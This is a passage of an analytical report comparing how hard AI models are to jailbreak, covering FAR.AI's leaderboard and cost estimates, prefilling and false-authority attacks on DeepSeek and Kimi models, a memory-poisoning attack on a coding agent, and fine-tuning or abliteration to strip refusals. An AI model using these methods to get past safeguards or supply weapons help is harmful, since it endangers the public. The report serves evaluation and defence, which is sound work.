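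An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied, addressed the original request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly passed only 2.3% of the failed attempts but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. The published counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low.

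### Four closed American models

The table shows how many of the combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain.

| Model | Random search, of 1,000 | Expert-guided, of 500 | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

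These differences cannot come from the developers' country or the availability of the weights, because all four models are American and closed. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, but none did against Claude or GPT. The result of comparing one Chinese model with one American model could therefore depend heavily on which American model the tester chose.

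Chance does not explain the ranking either. The 95% confidence interval for the share of random combinations that work is about 5% to 8% for Grok and 1% to 3% for Gemini. For a model with no successes in 1,000, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

The zeros are also unlikely to be grading errors. The hand-checked sample included 100 randomly chosen attempts on each of two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among them. In the full test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded no universal jailbreaks either, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's results do not depend on a single release. By contrast, random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

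Expert guidance increased the share of working combinations from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The expert's combinations tended to succeed most often where random ones had, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs. The expert mostly avoided techniques that contribute nothing and did not reveal a new kind of weakness.

Direct requests would have revealed almost none of this. The team put each of the 360 requests to each model ten times without any jailbreak and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Claude answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini one each, and Grok 15, so this test shows no difference in safety between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol.

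### Turning jailbreaks into dollars

Each headline cost is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures imply spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The costs include the price of using the models but not the labour of building the toolkit, so they are mainly useful for comparing models. An attacker without the toolkit would face different costs.

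A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one domain costs $58 on average, and random search found no universal jailbreak for it in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates this result by describing $58 as enough to obtain harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

An average over dozens of jailbreaks also differs from what an attacker who wants only one would spend. Timm and colleagues estimate that separately, for someone who tries combinations in random order, gives each a short screening test and fully tests only those that pass:

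cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × (*V*/*W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt. The screening test uses *K*₁ = 8 requests, and *s* is the average chance that a combination passes it. The full test uses *K* = 103 requests, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. *V* is the number of combinations and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *V*/*W* is roughly how many the attacker tries before finding one that passes both. *R* increases the cost when the successful combinations are near-duplicates.

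Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, one combination in ten passes screening and one in 20 passes both tests. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 20 combinations, for a total cost of $70. If *R* is 2, the estimate doubles to $140.

The last factor, *R*, is debatable because someone drawing at random from a fixed pool will find one of ten near-duplicates as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks. *R* makes more sense as an adjustment for how many separate weaknesses a model has, since a developer could block ten near-duplicates with one fix.

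The table gives the resulting estimates, with and without the screening test.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
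| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini in all four domains where random search succeeded, and it remained cheaper under every change of settings the team tried. The ranking of the domains by cost is less stable. Grok's cyber safeguards cost $24 to break by the simple average, the figure FAR.AI publicised, but cyber is the most expensive of the four domains by the stricter method. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates.

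The $14,200 figure calls for more caution than the others because it is a statistical lower limit. It applies where the search found no working combinations, and it is calculated from the largest share that could work and still be consistent with that result. The limit is the same for Claude and GPT in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the search and can't be used to rank those models.

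The lower limit for Claude and GPT is also the same with and without screening, although screening made the other estimates five to eleven times lower. If screening reduced this limit by the same factor, it would be between about $1,300 and $3,100. Claude and GPT would still be much more expensive to break than Grok, but the evidence would no longer establish a hundredfold difference. Their true cost could be far higher than these limits, since the search never found a jailbreak for them.

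### The part played by outer filters

The leaderboard measures the safety of a company's whole service, including its filters. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each API rejected a direct request before the model generated any text. The table averages across the two sets of requests.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
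| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Anthropic's service blocked every direct request before Claude could answer, so its perfect score is good evidence about the service but provides very little evidence of how well Anthropic trained Claude itself to refuse.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are more informative about training. OpenAI's service blocked few direct requests about chemical weapons, nuclear material or explosives, yet the search found no universal jailbreak in those domains either. Either the model's trained refusals blocked the attacks, or OpenAI has monitoring that interrupts the model after it begins to answer.

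Biology is the only domain in which all four services blocked most direct requests, and the only one in which random search broke none of them. The filters are probably part of the reason. However, the automated graders missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in the hand-checked sample. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%, too low to count as a universal jailbreak. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, these grading errors make random search's failure in biology weaker evidence that the services are robust.

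Blocking direct requests does not guarantee resistance to disguised ones. xAI's service blocked 39% of direct chemical requests, a higher share than Google's or OpenAI's. But by the stricter estimate, jailbreaking Grok cost less for chemical weapons than for any other domain.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested reliably yields practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Failing means that a model lacks defences other companies already use.

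The recommended defences are monitors that read the model's reasoning or its internal activity, independent filters on requests and answers, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. Of these, only the effects of training are included in downloaded weights, so the standard suits hosted services better than model releases.

The 75% threshold also leaves a gap. An attack that works on 70% of chemical weapons requests would not count as universal, but it would still be very useful to an attacker, who could try a different jailbreak on the remaining 30%.

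Timm and colleagues also excluded adaptive attacks, the strongest class, from the leaderboard because running them at this scale would cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore apply only to fixed attacks built from known techniques.

Even so, the zeros are better than some specialists had expected. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was until recently fairly pessimistic about building effective defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

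### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The July leaderboard included no Chinese models, but FAR.AI has tested several separately. In its launch post, FAR.AI stresses how unevenly American companies protect their models. The Chinese models it tested showed a different pattern, refusing nearly every direct request but almost none under attack.

*Security Stress Test*, published in May 2026, covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The testers then tried three attacks that need no expertise in machine learning.

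| Class of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged | 100% | 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Writing the opening of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The attack that took the least effort was also the most successful. Someone had shared it on social media for use against the previous model, so DeepSeek could have found it and trained V4-Pro to resist it. The testers used DeepSeek's official API, so any filters on that service also failed to stop the attacks.

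FAR.AI's result appears to conflict with the MLCommons benchmark, in which V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers under eleven known attacks than when asked plainly. But MLCommons averaged over attacks that it applied to every model, and V4-Pro may have learned to recognise their style. FAR.AI reported attacks that suited V4-Pro, including one that the model's users had already discovered. FAR.AI's result matters more for judging misuse, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

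V4-Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding after it was jailbroken. FAR.AI later relied on this when it used a jailbroken V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for the leaderboard and the lists of details for grading answers. The team chose open-weight models to rate the drafts because proprietary ones often refused.

Earlier research had found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and CAISI saw some loss of detail with GLM-5.2. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. Developers of strong models therefore cannot count on jailbroken answers being useless.

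### Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI found nearly the same contrast in the strongest Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the testers started each of its answers with the same short text, it complied with up to 99.4%. The attack worked in every domain tested, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

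The attack works because a language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an answer that begins by agreeing is likely to continue that way. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can write the opening of an answer, but users of a hosted service can do so only if the provider allows it. This makes the attack a more serious problem for open-weight models, although DeepSeek's API also allowed it.

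*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. This precaution does not depend on refusals, because a jailbreak that overcomes them cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

But the cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. So the released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, and a few lines of text are enough to stop it from refusing to help.

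### Chinese models inside a coding agent

Coding agents give an attacker more places to put misleading material than a chat window does. *Jailbreaking Qoder’s Cyber Safeguards* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qoder CLI, a command-line coding agent, with recent Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi models. The paper's adaptive attack used the agent's project memory, which holds stored notes that the agent trusts. For each new request, the attack selected a similar example that had already succeeded.

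The attack succeeded on 27 to 30 of the 30 malicious cyber requests, depending on the model. With so few requests, the differences among the four models could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 73% to 98% for a score of 27 and 88% to 100% for a score of 30.

The testers first had to jailbreak a few tasks by hand, covering six kinds of cyberattack. After that, the attack could handle new requests automatically. The result also shows that the weakness affects more than one Chinese developer, though not all of them. GLM-5.2, which refused most malicious cyber requests in CAISI's test, was not among the four models.

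### Why the Chinese results do not fit on the leaderboard

Kimi's 99.4% does not justify ranking it below Grok 4.5 as the least robust model, because the two models' results measure different things. The leaderboard measures how common universal jailbreaks are among the combinations tested and how much it costs to find one. The tests of Chinese models measure how often a particular attack works once somebody has found it. Grok's best jailbreaks may also succeed nearly every time.

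The attacks differ too. The leaderboard sent fixed prompts to hosted models and excluded both adaptive attacks and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The Qoder test used an adaptive attack, and the Kimi result depends on prefilling. The DeepSeek test recorded the attacker's working time, whereas the leaderboard counted only the price of using the models.

The results can still be partly compared, because two of the attacks on V4-Pro used ordinary prompts broadly similar to the leaderboard's techniques, which include false claims of authority. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations of such techniques. An old public jailbreak succeeded against V4-Pro after 15 minutes' work. DeepSeek's service was almost certainly much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but the evidence is not enough to tell whether it was easier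 than xAI's.

A fair comparison would run the same 1,500 combinations on Chinese models and on an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. Running the models on the tester's own machines would also prevent any provider's filters from affecting the result.

Newer closed models appear on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses another scale, the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so OpenAI's model was again harder to break than Google's. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 of them would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% against Neon. The real figures are probably lower because some requests are harder than others.

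### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's random search, this measure accounts for skilled people who invent new attacks and adapt them to the target. Davies gave three comparisons.

| Models compared | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
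| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model on different subjects | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The difficulty of jailbreaking varied more by subject than by provider. One model was about 30 times harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful purposes, while the gap between providers was about tenfold. Companies protect some subjects far more heavily than others, which helps explain how a developer can report strong safeguards against biological weapons while users post successful jailbreaks on other subjects within hours.

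Davies did not name the models, so nobody can sort these results by country or openness. Davies also called working time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the skill and luck of a small team, and the 10-minute result for the older model came from a public attack the team already knew. But the testers were probably becoming more skilled, in which case the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours understates the improvement in safeguards.

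In a public red-teaming competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the larger improvements in robustness to companies' targeted investment in classifiers and robustness training.

Davies reported much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can change. FAR.AI's summary of the talk says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but Davies did not give that figure in the talk, and the summary does not explain how it was calculated.

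The institute's success against every model is consistent with the leaderboard's zeros, because its experts could adapt their attacks, which FAR.AI's search did not allow, and the talk took place before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved, as they had over the previous two years.

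## Robustness when the attacker holds the weights

Jailbreak tests measure the refusals a developer trained into a model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those refusals, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence about what that person could get the model to do.

### Why a prompt-based score is a lower bound

Anyone with the weights can use any attack that works through a chat window. They can also run the model without the provider's filters, remove its refusals by abliteration, or fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

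An attacker will choose whichever method works best. If prompts, fine-tuning and abliteration would obtain answers to shares *P*, *F* and *A* of harmful requests, the attacker can reach

max(*P*, *F*, *A*)

This can't be lower than *P*, which is all a prompt-based test measures. CAISI called its misuse scores for GLM-5.2 lower bounds for this reason. The true figure can be far higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request but answered almost all of them under prefilling, without any change to its weights.

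Removing a model's refusals can be cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Larger models cost more to alter and run, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, is far too big for a home computer. However, one well-equipped group could alter such a model and offer it to everyone else online. Removing refusals can also make a model's answers worse.

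The effect of the provider's filter alone is harder to measure. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with the filter active and on another company's servers without it, and found that the results differed materially. But Agarwal also switched off the model's reasoning in the second setup, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the filter caused.

Developers also can't patch released weights. When a provider learns of a new jailbreak, it can retrain its hosted model or add a filter, and every user of the service gets the fix. An open-weight developer can publish a better version, but the copies people already have stay as they were. For example, if DeepSeek blocked the public jailbreak that FAR.AI used against V4-Pro on its own API, the jailbreak would still work on downloaded copies. Unless its holder adds defences, a downloaded model becomes easier to jailbreak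 as people discover more attacks.

### "Illusory Safety"

Three days after Cisco published its test of R1, FAR.AI showed in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) how much fine-tuning can change a model. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which were the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune. They also fine-tuned DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, but not R1 itself.

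The attack trained each model to obey a jailbreak. Murphy and colleagues then measured each model's refusal rate on harmful requests and scored its answers for harmfulness. The score also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Almost 100% | Very few |
| Harmfulness score | At most 6% (Gemini) | Over 80% for every model |

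Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between developers' models. With jailbreak prompts alone, R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the other models, though the gaps varied with the jailbreak. After fine-tuning, all four models gave harmful help most of the time. The choice of developer may therefore matter very little to an attacker who can retrain the model, though it may matter a great deal to one who can only type prompts.

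The scores are less reliable near the top of the scale. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. Murphy and colleagues therefore reported a lower-scoring version after reading its answers to check that they were usually detailed.

The closed models shared the weakness because their owners sold fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data, but the team got harmful examples past both companies' checks. Google did not block such data before training. Murphy and colleagues argued that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these particular attacks. A company can add such a filter to a closed model even after a customer fine-tunes it, because the model still runs on the company's servers.

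The 2025 experiment can't show whether customers could do the same to the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models, because a company can withdraw fine-tuning, restrict it to approved customers or test the fine-tuned model before allowing its use. The DeepSeek result still applies, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them.

### Altered models in a counter-terrorism benchmark

People also publish altered models for others to download. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. The pilot covered 23 open-weight and four closed models. Third parties had altered two of the open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

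The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers. Their prompts covered 26 of the 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism they had identified. Each prompt was a single message with no jailbreak, and the testers did not retry after a refusal. They worded the prompts in three ways: with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or with a claim to be doing research.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 57% |
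| A warning or refusal followed by the requested content | 15% |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance by the two altered models | 89% and 100% |

About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

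Among the unaltered models, neither openness nor country explained the ranking well. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind. Small differences in rank could be due to chance, since each model gave about 90 answers on average. The ranking is not evidence of robustness under attack, because the pilot used no jailbreaks.

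The altered models complied far more often than the average model in the pilot. Their original versions may have been less cautious than average, so the pilot averages can't show exactly how much the alterations changed them. Still, with compliance rates of 89% and 100%, the altered models retain very little of whatever safety training the original developers had done. Falcon3's good score likewise applies only to the version its developer released.

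Tech Against Terrorism prefers controls on how open models are evaluated and distributed, rather than a ban. The benchmark's makers want developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. They knew of no major open-weight release that had included such a test, but OpenAI had done something very similar almost a year earlier.

### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

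Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions held up. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and separately in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold in both areas.

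| Test | gpt-oss after hostile training | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating biological threats | Above the human expert baseline | Lower |
| Practical biology knowledge, multiple choice | Very capable | One point higher |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the human expert baseline | Lower |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slight gain, within the margin of error | Lower |
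| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0% | Also 0% |

A released model's score can be misleading. On the questions in the first row, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but it scored above the experts after OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further. A refusal test would have missed this ability.

In cybersecurity, hostile training added little because gpt-oss, a leading American open-weight model, had never refused any of the tasks. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, never refused to develop exploits either. OpenAI's protection here was that gpt-oss was not good enough at hacking. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which developers have strong commercial reasons to fix.

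Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models already available. The retrained model was generally more capable in biology than any of them, but often only slightly. The researchers did not give DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 the same hostile training, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than the comparison suggests. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little. OpenAI ran most of the tests itself but collaborated on another set with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On those tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with browsing.

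Wallace and colleagues may still have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in judging a release by what it adds to existing models. Several releases can each add only a little but together reach a dangerous level. If ten successive models each scored three points above the previous best, no single step would look large, but the last model would be 30 points above the starting level. Thinking Machines, another American developer, also relied mainly on added risk when it assessed its Inkling models, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in stages, each only as far as the evidence supports.

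### Moonshot's removal of cyber data

Moonshot defended Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting its training data, which an attacker cannot undo by removing the model's refusals. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to write exploits had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

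Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) and Constantin give these scores from the company's announcement:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
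| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The new model scored about 48 points higher than Kimi K3, and would have scored about 57 points higher than Kimi K3 without the cuts, so the cuts prevented only a sixth of the gain. Allowing three attempts makes the cuts' effect look somewhat smaller than it is. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

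The effect may be modest partly because Moonshot did not train the model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it probably kept much of K3's security knowledge. General coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve, also helps with writing exploits.

Moonshot's stated aim was to keep its open weights from extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is narrower than making the model safe. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. An attacker who wanted an open model could also have chosen DeepSeek's, which scored higher on Moonshot's test. The announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, so regulation may also have influenced the decision.

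Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the comparison, because the company has published neither the benchmark nor the version trained without the cuts. The only evidence for the size of the reduction is therefore Moonshot's own report. The model's remaining ability has been tested independently. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it attacks simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in June. That fits Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind. It also means anyone can now download a model about as good at these attacks as a leading closed model was in June.

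It is also unclear how well the cuts would survive fine-tuning. Someone with enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro on security material like what Moonshot removed, and the company's scores do not show how much ability this would restore. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is slightly encouraging about hostile training but not about filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Moonshot's comparison is better evidence of what filtering does because it used two versions of one model, but OpenAI's tests are more useful for judging what an attacker could do afterwards.

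Murphy and colleagues suggested a more ambitious defence, a model that stops working when someone tries to fine-tune it. At the time, no safeguard reliably survived fine-tuning.

### The same limit in every country

These methods of removing safeguards don't depend on who trained the model. OpenAI removed the refusals from its own gpt-oss, Lermen and colleagues from Meta's Llama 2, and FAR.AI from a DeepSeek model. In 2026, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin reported similar experiments on Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The same applies to Europe's open models. The HarmBench team trained a Mistral model for 16 hours to refuse more harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train it to refuse fewer.

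The limit applies to any developer that releases its weights, whatever its nationality, but it currently affects Chinese developers most because they publish the strongest open weights. If Anthropic released Claude's weights, attackers could remove its trained refusals too, and they could run the model without the filters that blocked every direct request in FAR.AI's test.

Prompt-based scores still matter for open-weight models. Many people use these models through hosted services and lack the skill or hardware to alter them, and businesses that run agents don't want to remove their defences. But for an attacker who can alter the weights, what the model can do matters more than how well it refuses. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments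 and companies therefore have about half a year to prepare after an ability appears in a closed model before attackers can get it without safeguards.

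## What developers disclose about their robustness training

Test scores show only how a model responds to attacks, so outsiders have to rely on what developers publish to learn how they trained it to resist them. A full account would describe the attacks used in training, give attack success rates before and after training, and state how much time and money the work took. Mazeika and colleagues came close for their small Mistral model, publishing the method, the computing time and the resulting scores. DeepSeek has published a good deal about how R1 performs under attack, but much less about how it trained R1 to resist.

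### DeepSeek's account of R1's safety training

The original January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* has no section on safety. It describes a final reinforcement learning stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, in which DeepSeek graded both the reasoning and the final answer for harmful content. In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), whose supplement includes an 11-page safety report. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called this a significant shift towards transparency, because Chinese firms had said less about safety than American ones.

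The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to build a reward model, which scores answers during training. R1's reinforcement learning then included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, roughly 8% of the prompts the supplement lists for that training. Most of the rest covered mathematics, coding, science, logic and general helpfulness. DeepSeek applied rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning.

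These figures do not show that DeepSeek neglected safety. The company had found that a model trained for long against a learned reward model may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of improving, so it had a technical reason to use such rewards sparingly. It is also not obvious that 12,000 is a small number, since Mazeika and colleagues needed only 180 constantly revised prompts.

The kind of prompt used in training probably matters more than the number, but developers disclose little about it. DeepSeek's description of its training data does not mention jailbreaks, so the company has documented general safety training but not robustness training.

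### DeepSeek's own jailbreak test

DeepSeek tested R1 against jailbreaks. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 subjects, such as cybercrime and privacy, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They combined these at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The table, from the supplement, gives the shares of unsafe answers and refusals under attack.

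| Model | Unsafe, asked plainly | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
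| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, the weights it released gave unsafe answers to almost six in seven jailbreak prompts, which is close to the results that Cisco and CAISI reported. Outside tests of R1 are hard to dismiss as the work of rivals or vendors when DeepSeek, which had the most reason to find a lower number, reported a similar one.

The table only partly supports DeepSeek's explanation that open models do worse because local copies have no filter. Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight Chinese model, gave about as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o and only slightly more than Claude. DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters their providers ran and does not say whether Qwen had one. But V3 had no filter and was still 50 points safer than R1.

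V3 and R1 share a base model, so something in their later training must account for that gap. Reasoning training could have weakened R1's refusals, or V3 could have had more safety training. The result also conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that R1 resisted jailbreak prompts somewhat better than V3. Both test sets were large enough to rule out chance. The most likely explanation is the choice of prompts, but nobody can check this because DeepSeek has not published its own.

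A sentence in the supplement also swaps two refusal rates, giving 79.8% for R1 with its filter and 87.3% for o1. The table, whose arithmetic is consistent, gives 87.3% for R1 with its filter and 79.8% for o1. The two rates should therefore also be swapped in the earlier discussion of CAISI's tests.

### What the filter adds

The filter accounts for nearly all of R1's resistance in these tests. According to the supplement, software checks the user's message against a list of sensitive keywords after each exchange. If there is a match, the system sends the conversation and eleven safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek published the full instructions for this review and advised anyone who runs R1 as a service to build a similar filter.

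The filter stopped about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, but only about two-thirds of its unsafe answers to plain questions. Jailbreak templates may contain more of the listed keywords, and under one of the standards the reviewer has to look out for manipulation. DeepSeek designed both the filter and the test, so the filter may have suited these templates particularly well.

KELA and FAR.AI had more success against DeepSeek's hosted models, although FAR.AI attacked a later one. Their results and DeepSeek's average of 4.3% can both be true. DeepSeek would have found the same average if 96 of the 2,232 templates worked every time and the others never did, and an attacker needs only one that works. The company may also filter its API differently from its chat service.

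The filter also raised R1's refusal rate on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Most of the additional refusals replaced unsafe answers, but the share of safe, informative answers fell by about five percentage points.

DeepSeek describes R1 as performing exceptionally well on questions about crime, but R1's results depend heavily on whether the filter is used. With the filter, 6.6% of its answers about crime were unsafe, compared with 28.9% without it, the highest rate of the six models tested. Across 50 languages, R1 scored 85.9 out of 100 with the filter, near Claude's 88.3, and 74.2 without it, near GPT-4o's 75.2. Those questions contained no jailbreaks, and a refusal earned four points out of five, which favours a system that refuses often.

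The HarmBench results show the same dependence. They also show how much of the harm was in R1's visible reasoning.

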